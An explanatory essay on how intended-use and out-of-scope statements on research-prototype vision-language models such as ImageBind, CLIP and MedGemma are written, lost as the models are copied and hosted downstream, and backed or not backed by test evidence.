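# Intended-use statements on research-prototype image-and-text models, and whether they limit real use

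## What a research prototype is and how it ends up in products

In machine learning, a research prototype is a model that its makers release so that others can study it or reproduce a result, rather than as a finished product. The makers usually attach an intended-use statement, a few sentences on who should use the model and for what. Many also list out-of-scope uses, which they do not intend the model for, whether or not a licence forbids them. These lists often include medicine, policing and hiring, which are high-risk domains, where a wrong output can seriously harm a person.

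Nothing in the model itself enforces the intended-use statement. Many research prototypes are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained numerical parameters (the "weights") and run them. The model works the same way in a hospital as in a university laboratory. It is therefore unclear whether these statements limit deployed use (use in a working product or service) or mostly record what the makers would have preferred.

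The models in question here are multimodal: they handle more than one kind of data, chiefly images and text.

### Encoders and assistants

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) defines a vision-language model as a function that takes visual and textual input and returns an output, such as a sentence, a label or a score. The model converts both pictures and words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and works on those. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) sorts the models in current use into two main types.

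A dual encoder turns a picture and a caption into separate embeddings. Training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of unrelated pairs apart, so the similarity of two embeddings measures how well a caption fits a picture. The model outputs this similarity score rather than text, which suits it to searching, sorting and filtering. OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known example. ImageBind, which Meta's AI research laboratory released in May 2023, extends the idea to six kinds of data: images and video, text, sound, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor readings.

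The page for an uploaded copy of Meta AI's *ImageBind* includes an example in which the user supplies three captions ("A dog.", "A car", "A bird") and a picture of each. ImageBind gives the dog picture a 99.8% match with the dog caption. Writing the captions was enough, without training the model on a list of those three categories. But the three percentages for each picture always add up to 100, so ImageBind would also score an X-ray as some mixture of dog, car and bird.

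An assistant takes a picture and a written question and generates a written answer. Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen models are examples. According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), recent designs have gradually converged on feeding the embeddings from a pretrained vision encoder into a pretrained language model. Manea and colleagues note that Gemma and Qwen both use vision encoders from SigLIP 2, a CLIP-like family. A person who picks Gemma therefore also picks its encoder, probably without looking at the encoder's documentation.

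Encoders can perform about as well as assistants, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a primitive version of assistants. Manea and colleagues gave both types the same test, in which two pictures differ in a single object, two captions differ in a single keyword, and the model has to match them correctly in every combination. Averaged over 14 languages, the best assistant got 67.2% of the items fully right and the best encoder 66.8%. The two types differ in who sees the output. A person reads an assistant's answer as prose and may take it as advice, while an encoder's score is usually used inside somebody else's software, where people don't see it.

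### The ImageBind statement

Meta AI's *Model Card for ImageBind* contains a short intended-use statement, and CLIP and LLaVA-Med, Microsoft's medical assistant, have them too. Under "Uses", Meta writes that "This model is intended only for research purposes" and hopes that researchers will use it for tasks such as searching one kind of data with another. Under "Out-of-Scope Use", Meta writes that it is "*NOT* intended to be used in any real world application" (capitals in the original), whether commercial or non-commercial.

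Meta gives several reasons for this. ImageBind may produce harmful associations, and anyone planning to use it in an application would need to investigate it first and probably retrain it on data for that purpose. It should work better on images like those on the web, because Meta trained it on such images, and its text component probably works only in English. In a further section, Meta adds that ImageBind inherits biases from the CLIP-like models it starts from, and that the datasets for sound, depth, heat and motion were fairly small. The heat images show only outdoor street scenes, and the depth images show only indoor scenes.

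The exclusion is broader than the Creative Commons licence on the same card, which rules out only commercial use. The licence would let a charity run a free photo-search service, but the statement would exclude it. The sentence about investigating and retraining softens the ban it follows, since a hopeful developer could read it as directions for turning the model into a product.

The phrase "research prototype" comes from the scientific paper, not the model card. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) ends its discussion of limitations by calling the model "a research prototype" that "cannot be readily used for real world applications", and refers the reader to an appendix on ethics. The appendix doesn't repeat the phrase, but it gives the reasons behind it, warning about unintended associations, inherited bias and narrow datasets, and recommends careful study of such models.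 The outright exclusion of some uses is in a different document from the label and the reasons for it.

Elsewhere, Meta raises practical uses for ImageBind. Another appendix of the same paper suggests that searching motion-sensor data with text queries has applications in healthcare. The launch post from Meta AI (2023) announces that the company is "open-sourcing" the model and mentions content moderation, creative design and search. The post calls these future possibilities and is written largely for researchers. But it has nothing like the card's exclusion, so a developer who read only the post would find several product ideas without a warning.

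ImageBind is also no longer Meta's latest work of this kind. *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (2025) introduced a family of encoders for sound, video and text. ImageBind's card is still a useful example because its exclusion is about as absolute as these statements get.

### Where model cards come from

A model card is a document published with a model that describes how it was made, its uses, its tests and its limitations. The idea comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by people who worked at Google. They were responding to commercial systems, including face recognition, that had gone into use with little documentation, so that errors came to light only when the people affected reported them. The paper proposed a record of one or two pages, with test results broken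 down by groups such as age, sex and skin type.

The card's intended-use section has prompts for the primary uses, the primary users and the out-of-scope uses, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still has the same three. Mitchell and colleagues took the out-of-scope prompt from warning labels on food and toys. Their own examples are mild. One is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", and another directs people with colour photographs to a more suitable model. Such notes help a reader who is comparing models choose the right one. Using the same format to rule out every real-world application is much more ambitious.

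The expected readers listed in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" include developers, organisations choosing a system, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy.

Most open models now have a model card, though often a short one. Open models are mostly shared on Hugging Face, a website that had 2.67 million public model repositories in February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards on 498 of the site's 500 most-downloaded open-weight models. Cards are less common among models in general. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covered 1.86 million models and found cards on 67% of them, with a median length of 238 words.

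Models that have cards also often lack a statement of which uses are out of scope. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked 500 cards by hand and found that 99% were missing this part. By that measure, ImageBind's card is rare in having one, and the usual problem is that the card sets no limit for users to obey.

### From posted weights to a product

Downstream use is everything that others do with a model after its release. ImageBind has gone through several steps of downstream use, and different people read its model card at each step.

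**Posted weights.** Meta put the code and the model card on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The most likely reader at this stage is a researcher who browses the repository before using it, but even then reading the card is optional. A tutorial from OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained models, has the user fetch the code and run one command that downloads the weights, with a link to the card for those who want more details. Some downloads don't involve a person at all. Wu and colleagues point out that download counts on Hugging Face include automatic retrievals by other software.

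Even people who read a model's documentation may overlook a research-only notice because they are checking something else, such as whether the model will fit in memory. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) drew on interviews with developers who reuse hosted models. The information that mattered to them included a model's origin, whether its published results hold up, its hardware needs and speed, and its licence.

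The dog, car and bird example comes from a copy of Meta AI's model that a user called nielsr uploaded to Hugging Face. The copy's page has a description, test scores, sample code and a licence line, but no sentence limiting the model to research and no section on out-of-scope uses. Most of the text came from *Add model card*, a proposed edit by a Hugging Face employee with the username merve that replaced a few lines of code with a full page. Meta's own readme has a heading that links to the model card, which merve's version lacks. The page also gives one licence in its metadata and a different one in its text. The edit seems to have been meant to make a bare page useful by adding code and scores, not to hide anything.

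Some copies keep the statement. TaskCLIP, another project on Hugging Face, includes a full copy of Meta AI's *Model Card for ImageBind*, with the research-only sentence and the out-of-scope section. The file is in a subfolder of a demonstration app, so a programmer might find it, but a visitor to the app almost certainly would not.

A **derivative** is a model that someone makes by training a released model further, compressing it or combining it with another model. PandaGPT, an assistant that joins the encoders of Meta AI's *ImageBind* to a language model, keeps ImageBind's readme in a separate folder. Whoever builds a derivative has good reason to read the original model's card. But people who download the derivative see its own page first, and Laufer and colleagues found that the original model's card is on average about twice as long as the derivative's.

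Derivative models can themselves be modified. Laufer and colleagues found 146 descendants of one IBM language model, spanning five generations. Models at least two rounds of modification away from the original account for 7% of model downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). For a limit written on the original to appear on these later models, developers have to repeat it at each round of modification.

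A hosting company runs the model on its own machines and charges for access. The customer sends in a picture or a sound and gets numbers back, without downloading the weights or the files that come with them. Replicate's page for one such service, *daanelson/imagebind*, has a single sentence about the non-commercial licence and research use in place of the model card. Whoever set up the service may have read the original card, but the customer reads the page, or only the instructions for sending requests.

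Finally, the model becomes a component of a product, such as the search box of a photo archive or a filter that sorts uploads for moderators. One engineer may have read the model card some months before launch, but the manager who approved the product probably did not. The people whose pictures pass through the product usually can't find out which encoder it contains, although they are the affected individuals Mitchell and colleagues hoped a model card would help.

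### What a statement needs in order to work

An intended-use statement must meet five conditions to change what someone does. Chae and colleagues' complaints about current practice relate to most of them.

1. **It reaches them.** The person who decides on the use has to meet the text before deciding. An intact copy in a subfolder does not count for much.
2. **It is definite.** Readers must be able to tell whether their own plan is in or out. "Any real world application" does fairly well on this, though a free public demonstration would be arguable. Chae and colleagues object to vaguer lines, such as a warning that a model may generate harmful content, when no test procedure or observed failure stands behind them.
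3. **It binds or persuades them.** Binding takes a contract or a licence, and American courts, they note, have been sceptical of terms that sit behind a link without proper notice. Persuasion takes reasons the reader believes. The point about street scenes and indoor rooms is a better reason than most, because a developer can check it against the job at hand.
4. **A breach can be seen.** A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch the traffic. The makers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor what others do with them. An encoder is an especially awkward case, because all it leaves behind may be the order of some search results.
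5. **A breach costs something.** The cost might be a lost account, a forced takedown, a lawsuit or a lost customer. Someone whom the reasons have already persuaded will comply without it, and without anybody watching. For everyone else, a limit with no cost attached is a request.

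## Working out what the model's size and tests support

Makers usually justify a limit on use by citing the model's tests or its scale, meaning its parameter count, amount of training data, image resolution and range of languages. They often blame scale for a weakness without showing that scale causes it.

A measured limitation is one that the model's makers found in a test, so they can report how badly the model did and under what conditions. An asserted limitation is one they state without such a test. Assertions can be reasonable. A company that trained a model almost entirely on English can expect worse answers in Thai, and a company that has never tried its model on mammograms can say so without an experiment. But a measured limitation is more useful, because developers can compare the test conditions with their own use.

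### Limits that makers put down to scale

Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B is an open-weight assistant with 15 billion parameters, which Microsoft released in March 2026. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, write that "like many models of its size" it struggles with extremely detailed or nuanced images. They report no test that varies only the size, and their comparison with other companies' models suggests a cause other than size. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B has about half as many parameters but beat Microsoft's model on eight of ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.2 and Microsoft's model 76. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL is four times as large as the 8B version but scored slightly lower on OCRBench, at 88.5.

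Training data is another possible explanation. Microsoft trained its model on 200 billion tokens of image-and-text data (a token is a small chunk of text or image), while Qwen3-VL was trained on more than a trillion. But the two models differ in many other ways, so blaming the data would also be a guess.

Aneja and colleagues tested the effect of image resolution by training a 5-billion-parameter variant and changing the maximum number of image tokens it could take in. Raising the maximum from 2,048 to 3,600, roughly the detail of a 720p video frame, lifted the score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 9.2 to 17.5. That benchmark tests whether a model can locate buttons and other controls in high-resolution screenshots of professional software. The score on MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, hardly changed (45.2 to 44.9). The extra resolution helped the variant find small targets, but it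 still missed more than four in five of them. These figures don't apply directly to the released model, which is three times as large.

In the model card *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B* (2026), Microsoft warns of worse results outside English because it trained the model mainly on English. This limit is an assertion, because although Microsoft lists more than a dozen benchmarks, on subjects such as diagrams, charts and screens, it describes none of them as a test of other languages. Microsoft also calls the model unsuitable for medical diagnosis, and the closest benchmark to a clinical test is a set of college exam questions. The lack of a clinical test is itself a good reason for the medical limit.

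Some makers are more specific about which tasks cause errors but still give no error rate. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that an assistant from the Chinese video company Kuaishou can misread Chinese characters in dense or stylised text and confuse similar species of animals and plants. It describes the rate of reading errors only as "non-negligible". Someone building a menu translator would know from this what to test, but not whether to expect one wrong character in ten or one in a thousand.

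MedGemma, Google's 2025 family of open-weight medical models, comes in sizes of 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Several limits in Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* concern gaps in testing, and Google applies them to both sizes. Google tested the models mainly on questions about a single image. It did not test them on comparing several images or on multi-turn conversations, and its safety tests used mostly English prompts. These limits are easy to act on. For example, a developer who wants to compare this year's X-ray with last year's can see that Google has no results for that task and that they would have to produce their own.

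### The CLIP bias probes

A test score depends on the model, the pictures, the question and how someone reads the output, so a defensible limitation has to state those conditions. An older set of experiments at OpenAI shows how much they can affect a score.

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP assign each of 10,000 photographs of people to one category. The photographs came from FairFace, a dataset labelled by race, sex and age. Fourteen of the categories covered seven racial groups, each split into men and women. The researchers added four non-human categories ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

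CLIP put 4.9% of the photographs in a non-human category. The rate was about 14% for photographs of Black people and under 8% for every other group. CLIP put 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women in a crime category. By race, the crime rates ranged from 1.3% for East Asian people to 24.9% for white people, with 16.4% for Black people. A single overall bias score would have hidden that the non-human and crime rates were highest for different racial groups.

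Children had the highest error rates. CLIP put 35.0% of the three- to nine-year-olds in one of the seven added categories. When Agarwal and colleagues added a "child" category, the rate for that age group fell to 4.3%, while the rate for people in their thirties barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. The weights and the photographs were the same in both tests. The first list described people only as men or women, so no label fit a small child well, and CLIP probably assigned a poor match. ImageBind would likewise have to label an X-ray as a dog, a car or a bird if those were the only options.

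The threshold for accepting a label also affects which labels CLIP gives people. In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues showed CLIP pictures of members of the US Congress and kept every label that scored above a set threshold. At a threshold of 4%, the highest-scoring labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

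CLIP could also recognise celebrities, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for that. It picked the right name for 59.2% of pictures when choosing from 100 names, and for 43.3% when choosing from 1,000. Someone who had tested CLIP only on everyday objects would have had no evidence that it could identify faces, and might not have thought to rule that use out.

The researchers chose words like "gorilla" to provoke errors, and no sensible product would offer them as categories for people, so the percentages don't predict how often people in a real photo archive would get insulting labels. But the "child" result doesn't depend on choosing an offensive word. Leaving out an ordinary word changed the error rate eightfold for one age group, and developers using CLIP write their own lists of categories. A good score on one list is therefore weak evidence about another, and Agarwal and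 colleagues conclude that accuracy benchmarks alone can't show whether a model is fit for deployment.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a developer fixes the categories, tests the model on 300 new pictures and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of getting all 300 pictures right is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1% and smaller when p is higher. The test therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. A common shortcut for approximating this bound when a test finds no errors is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

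An upper bound of 1% on the error rate allows up to 1,000 errors a day in a service that processes 100,000 pictures a day, which may or may not be good enough.

The calculation assumes that the test pictures resemble the ones the product will receive, and that the cases are independent. The second assumption often fails. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a health-records test with 4,377 questions about only 19 synthetic patients. A model that misreads one patient's record may get many questions wrong at once. A perfect score on this test would therefore be equivalent to a perfect score on somewhere between 19 and 4,377 independent cases. With 19 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 15%.

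Some test sets are very small. MedGemma's results include 25 questions from AfriMed-QA, a collection of African medical questions. The 4-billion-parameter model got 13 right, or 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to about 70%. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives 56% for the next version, which is one more correct answer.

In *MedGemma Technical Report*, a radiologist compared 306 chest X-ray reports written by the model with the originals. The radiologist judged that 81% of the model's reports would have led to the same clinical decision or a better one, so about 58 presumably would have led to a worse one. The sampling error is only four or five percentage points either way. But the comparison relied on a single radiologist, who knew which reports came from the model, and a larger sample would not correct either weakness.

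In addition, the radiologist judged the pretrained version of the model, but Google recommends the instruction-tuned version (further trained to follow requests) for most applications. On an automated measure of report accuracy, the pretrained version scored 29.5 and the instruction-tuned version 21.9. Google attributes the difference to reporting style, which may well be right, but a developer who starts from the recommended version can't assume that the 81% applies to it.

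### When the condition is rare

An accurate measurement can still mislead if the condition is much rarer in practice than in the test. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows its results for 1,000 patients in a test set where half are ill, and for 1,000 patients in a clinic where 2% are.

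| | Test set, 50% ill | Clinic, 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 20 |
| True alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 16% |
| F1 score | 90 | 26 |

The detector performs equally well in both columns, with an overall accuracy of 90%. But in the clinic, the 980 healthy patients produce 98 false alarms, compared with 18 true ones. Specificity would have to rise to about 98% for half the alarms to be correct. The detector might still be useful for moving scans up a radiologist's queue, since it catches 18 of the 20 ill patients, but it would be a poor basis for starting treatment. Readers can't judge whether 90% accuracy is good enough for either use without knowing how common the disease is.

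For *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, Google tested the model on 3D scans with yes-or-no questions about each condition, and balanced the test so that half the correct answers were yes. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't directly estimate how many of the model's yes answers would be right in a hospital.

The last row of the table may help explain another puzzling result. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of ill patients the model catches. *MedGemma Technical Report* gives the 4-billion-parameter model an F1 of 88.9 on one set of chest X-rays and 40.5 on another, although both sets come from the same collection and cover the same five conditions. For the higher figure, the testers used labels that radiologists had checked and left out cases where the label was missing or uncertain. For the lower one, they used the original labels and counted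 those cases as healthy. Leaving out the missing and uncertain cases removes many healthy ones, which tends to raise F1, as it does in the table. The better labels probably helped too. Either number alone would give a false impression of how well the model reads chest X-rays.

### What a larger model fixes

Writers who blame a weakness on a model's size imply that a bigger model wouldn't have it. Google tested two sizes of MedGemma on the same tasks, which allows a fairly direct check of this. The scores below come from *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, which also covers a retrained 4-billion-parameter version and Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model.

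| Task | MedGemma 1, 4B | MedGemma 1, 27B | MedGemma 1.5, 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 64.4 | 85.3 | 69.1 | 95.1 |
| Five conditions on chest X-rays (F1, checked labels) | 88.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 64.9 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 63.4 |
| Change between two chest X-rays | 61.1 | 50.1 | 65.7 | 62.9 |
| Conditions on 3D MRI scans | 51.3 | 57.4 | 64.7 | 55.5 |

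The gap on written exam questions shrinks with size. The 27-billion-parameter model scored about 21 points higher than the small one, and Gemini 3 Pro scored another 10 points higher. Part of the 21-point difference may come from extra computation rather than size, since Google notes that it let the 27-billion-parameter model use more when answering.

Size helped much less with images. Chest X-ray scores barely changed, and the larger MedGemma was worse at judging change between two X-rays. This is probably because both sizes use the same kind of 400-million-parameter image encoder, so nearly all the extra parameters are in the part that handles language. Retraining the small model improved the eye-disease score as much as switching to the large one. The retrained small model also beat Gemini 3 Pro on MRI scans, though its training scans came from the same network of diagnostic centres as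 the test scans, which probably helped.

Bias can get worse with scale. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), an audit of multilingual CLIP-type models, cites earlier work in which larger models amplified gender and race bias when the training data were imbalanced. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large public training set, cites a finding that models can learn subtler human biases from bigger datasets.

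Making a model larger doesn't make up for a lack of testing where it will be used. QoQ-Med is an open medical assistant from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with versions of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In *QoQ-Med*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) call it unsuitable for clinical deployment before extensive real-world testing, such as human trials, and they make no exception for the larger version. Going from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the average F1 from 28.6 to 31.6 out of 100, but lowered it from 32.1 to 25.7 on CT scans and from 25.3 to 22.4 on mammograms. Dai and colleagues also trained the larger version at lower numerical precision, so size isn't the only difference. Even a large gain on every kind of scan wouldn't have shown how doctors would use the answers or how well the model would work with another hospital's equipment.

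Google narrowed one of MedGemma's testing gaps without making the model larger. Version 1.5 has 4 billion parameters, the same as the small original, but Google trained and tested it on 3D scans and pairs of X-rays. The old warning that nobody had evaluated the model on several images at once is now out of date. But its measured performance is still severely limited. Version 1.5 scored 64.7% on the MRI test, where guessing would score 50%, and Google still advises against deploying it without further clinical training.

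## Writing the clauses on intended and excluded uses

Developers who know what their tests support still have to state the limits for readers whose plans they don't know. A good clause lets those readers tell whether their plan fits the intended use. Many current clauses settle the obvious cases, such as a clinic that wants a chatbot to diagnose its patients, but not the cases people would argue about, often because one word is too vague.

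### Ten releases compared

The table below compares ten notices, most of them from 2025 or 2026. The oldest is for CLIP and comes from OpenAI's *Model Card*. Five are for medical models. Microsoft's LLaVA-Med answers questions about biomedical images, and Microsoft Research's LLaVA-Rad drafts the findings for a chest X-ray report. Dai and colleagues posted a short notice with QoQ-Med, and Google put MedGemma's notice near the end of a long model card. UniReason-Med is a newer research model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

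The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, wrote two of the others. One is the card for Molmo 2, its assistant for pictures and video, which also appears in *Molmo2-8B*, the copy of the release posted by the software company Red Hat's AI group. The other, *MolmoAct2*, covers a model for controlling robots. A user called jasonwu posted Salesforce's standard notice for research releases with a text-only model, but nothing in the wording is specific to text. Microsoft's *Phi-4-multimodal-instruct* is included for contrast, because Microsoft offers that model for commercial use.

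| Release | Intended user | Permitted purpose | Excluded uses | Reason given | How long the limit lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | AI researchers | Studying the abilities and biases of vision models | All deployed use; surveillance and face recognition; languages other than English | Results vary with the list of categories; few norms for testing surveillance | Deployed use "currently"; surveillance "always" |
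| LLaVA-Med v1.5 (2024) | AI researchers | Reproducing the paper; research on biomedical images and text | All deployed use; clinical care and decisions | Narrow benchmarks | No end given |
| LLaVA-Rad (2024) | Researchers | Drafting chest X-ray findings in English, for research | Clinical care and decisions; non-medical images; health data without consent | Not designed for clinics; may make errors | No end given |
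| QoQ-Med (2025) | Researchers | Research | Clinical deployment | No real-world testing or official approval | Until extensive real-world testing |
| MedGemma 1 (2025) | Developers in healthcare and life sciences | A starting point for healthcare applications | Use without validation or adaptation; direct clinical use | Benchmarks show only baseline ability | General use: until validated or adapted. Direct clinical use: no end given |
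| UniReason-Med (2025 or later) | Researchers | Research on medical reasoning | Diagnosis, treatment decisions, real patient care | Outputs may be wrong or biased | No end given |
| Molmo 2 (2025) | Researchers and educators | Research and education | None named | Terms attached to the training data | No end given |
| MolmoAct2 (2026) | Robot developers | Further training for a particular robot | Use as a ready-made controller | A general model for several robot types | Until further training |
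| Salesforce notice (undated) | Researchers | Research in support of a paper | None; extra care in "high-risk scenarios" | Not evaluated for every purpose | Until the user evaluates it |
| Phi-4-multimodal (2025) | Companies and researchers | Commercial and research use | None named | None needed | Does not apply |

All five medical models in the table come with some exclusion of clinical use, each worded differently. Only OpenAI names surveillance, although a general assistant such as Molmo 2 could also search camera footage.

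The Phi-4-multimodal row shows that a model that handles images and text need not be limited to research. Microsoft rules out every deployed use of LLaVA-Med in one sentence, but it offers Phi-4-multimodal for "broad multilingual and multimodal commercial and research use" and lists suitable tasks, including reading text in images, understanding charts and comparing several pictures. A maker that wants people to use its model can evidently name suitable tasks without difficulty, and a developer who wants to read receipts can quickly find that task on the list.

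### CLIP, clause by clause

Several makers have copied CLIP's exclusions, so any fault in them spreads. OpenAI sets four limits.

The broadest exclusion on CLIP's model card is that "any deployed use case", commercial or not, is "currently out of scope". OpenAI's reason is that CLIP's results depend heavily on the categories it has to choose from, as the experiment with the missing "child" label showed, so "untested and unconstrained deployment" could do harm. But the exclusion also covers a company that fixes its list of categories and tests CLIP on its own pictures, and that reason doesn't apply to such a company. Elsewhere on the card, OpenAI writes that anyone deploying such a model will first need to study it carefully in the setting where it will run. That seems to allow deployment after careful study, but OpenAI doesn't mention this in the exclusion itself.

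The limit on "image search in a constrained environment", which OpenAI counts as a non-deployed use, is less strict. OpenAI does not recommend such searches without thorough testing in the same setting, on a fixed set of categories. This is probably the most useful of the four clauses, because a developer can meet the condition. However, OpenAI doesn't define "non-deployed". If forty archivists use a search tool every day on a closed collection, the environment is constrained, but most people would also call the tool deployed.

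OpenAI uses its strongest wording for surveillance and face recognition. "Certain use cases" in this area are "always" out of scope, however well the model performs. But OpenAI justifies this permanent ban with a temporary reason, that such uses "can be premature currently" because there aren't enough testing norms or checks on fair use. The ban would remain even if those norms arrived and the reason no longer applied. The clause is also vague, because OpenAI never lists which uses it means.

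The last limit is to English, and the reason is simple. OpenAI didn't deliberately train CLIP on other languages or test it in them.

### What an undated "currently" is worth

OpenAI dates the model to January 2021. The same text was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, on a page that listed 6.4 million downloads in the previous month. Readers could take "currently" to mean that the ban stands until OpenAI withdraws it, or that it applied in January 2021 and may no longer apply.

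Part of OpenAI's reasoning still holds, because CLIP's weights haven't changed and it is as sensitive to the list of categories as before. But developers have had more than five years to work out how to test it, and a reader can't tell whether OpenAI was waiting for a better model, better tests or something else.

OpenAI's silence doesn't prove much. The text on Hugging Face is a modified copy of the card in OpenAI's own CLIP repository, so a change to the original wouldn't necessarily reach the page where people download the model. It seems safest to assume that an undated "currently" stays in force until someone changes it, and that it isn't evidence that anyone has reviewed the question since.

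MedGemma is easier to follow over time because Google dates its releases and repeats the limits it wants to keep. Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, which announced version 1.5, repeated the warning against use without validation or adaptation. The warning was still on Google DeepMind's MedGemma page in July 2026. Google may simply have copied it from earlier text, but it was still publishing the warning alongside the current model.

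### Naming a high-risk domain

Salesforce's notice describes high-risk domains only by how much is at stake. In the text that jasonwu posted, the company asks users to follow best practices when choosing uses, "particularly for high-risk scenarios" in which errors could seriously affect people's lives, rights or safety. A developer who wants to sort photographs of damaged cars for an insurer has to decide alone whether this affects anyone's rights, and then what best practice requires. A cautious developer and an eager one will probably decide differently, and neither will have broken a rule, because the company doesn't exclude any uses.

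Microsoft excludes a field of use when it calls LLaVA-Med unsuitable for "any clinical setting". The phrase clearly covers a hospital ward, but it is less clear whether it covers a medical school, a drug company's laboratory or a hospital's billing office.

*UniReason-Med* names the tasks for which the model must not be used: "clinical diagnosis, treatment decisions, or real patient care". A developer can check a plan directly against this list. Named tasks settle more cases than a general warning does, mainly because a general warning requires the developer to first estimate how badly an error could hurt somebody, and the person making that estimate usually wants the project to go ahead.

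Naming the excluded tasks has a weakness too, because readers may treat the list as complete. UniReason-Med's makers don't mention setting insurance premiums from scans, for example, and an insurer could argue that this is neither diagnosis nor care. Developers can address this by writing both a general rule and a list of examples. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers document their models, reproduces an anonymised notice whose writers call their model unsuitable for high-risk settings and then list particular uses, such as assessing people for jobs, education or credit.

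Some makers define excluded uses by legal status instead. Microsoft Research excludes using LLaVA-Rad "as a diagnostic tool or as a medical device". Its wording lists the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment and prevention of disease, and closely follows the American legal definition of a medical device. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), which govern MedGemma, forbid any use that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. Wording like this may protect the maker, but a programmer needs a lawyer's help to apply it.

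In the same terms, Google defines "Clinical Use" as any use in diagnosing or treating patients, "including as part of a research study". Other makers could borrow this definition, because research-only notices often leave unclear whether they allow a hospital trial, which is both research and medical care for the patients in it. Google uses the definition to describe the approvals that a developer may need from health regulators, not to ban clinical use.

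### Hard cases

Before publishing a clause, makers can list a few borderline uses and ask two colleagues to judge independently whether the clause allows each one. If the colleagues disagree, the wording needs more work.

Suppose a radiologist has LLaVA-Rad draft the findings for a new chest X-ray, then corrects the draft and signs it. Microsoft Research excludes this use, because the signed report will guide somebody's treatment and the model card rules out direct clinical care and "any clinical decision making purpose". The radiologist could still edit drafts for old X-rays in an experiment that couldn't affect the patients. Other parts of the card seem to cover the excluded use. Microsoft Research describes the intended use as being "to generate draft findings of chest X-ray images in English", and the abstract on the card calls the model a promising tool "for real-world clinical applications".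 A reader has to combine these sentences with the exclusions to work out which uses are allowed.

Other makers' wording gives different answers to the same plan:

- *Netra-Med-V3-7B* is an individual developer's model, and people who want it must confirm that they won't use it "to inform clinical decisions or patient care". A draft report informs both, so the plan is out.
- Google writes that it doesn't intend MedGemma's outputs to "directly inform" diagnosis or treatment. A draft that the radiologist checks against the X-ray arguably informs the diagnosis only indirectly. In its developer guide, Google calls some versions of MedGemma well suited to generating medical image reports, but adds that the model "isn't yet clinical-grade". A developer who had validated the model for this task could make a decent case that the plan is in.
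- The makers of *VReason QwenVL* forbid using its outputs "as sole clinical evidence". The radiologist has the X-ray as well, so this sentence would allow the plan, although another line limits the model to research.

In the QoQ-Med paper, Dai and colleagues describe clinicians checking the model's diagnosis against the parts of the image it highlights, which is close to what the radiologist is doing. But Dai and colleagues rule out clinical deployment until someone has done the real-world testing they ask for. This excludes the radiologist's plan for now, though a proper trial of it seems to be exactly what they want. LLaVA-Rad's wording would exclude even a trial if the drafts influenced care.

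Suppose a hospital wants to let its staff search old scans by typing a description. A lecturer might use the search to find pictures of a collapsed lung for teaching. If a doctor uses the same search to find past cases that help with a current patient, the doctor is making a clinical decision with the model's help. If the maker excludes only clinical decisions, the hospital has to control who searches and why.

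Under CLIP's wording, a search tool open to all staff is most naturally read as a deployed use, which is out of scope. Even if the hospital could call it a constrained, non-deployed search, OpenAI would want thorough testing with "a specific, fixed class taxonomy". A free-text search has no fixed classes, because staff can type anything. The hospital could meet the testing condition by replacing the text box with a menu of, say, 40 findings and testing each of them.

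Google recommends that developers use another model, MedSigLIP, to find images by their content. MedSigLIP is an encoder based on the one in MedGemma. This recommendation is close to the advice Mitchell and colleagues imagined when they proposed model cards, and it is more useful to the hospital than a refusal.

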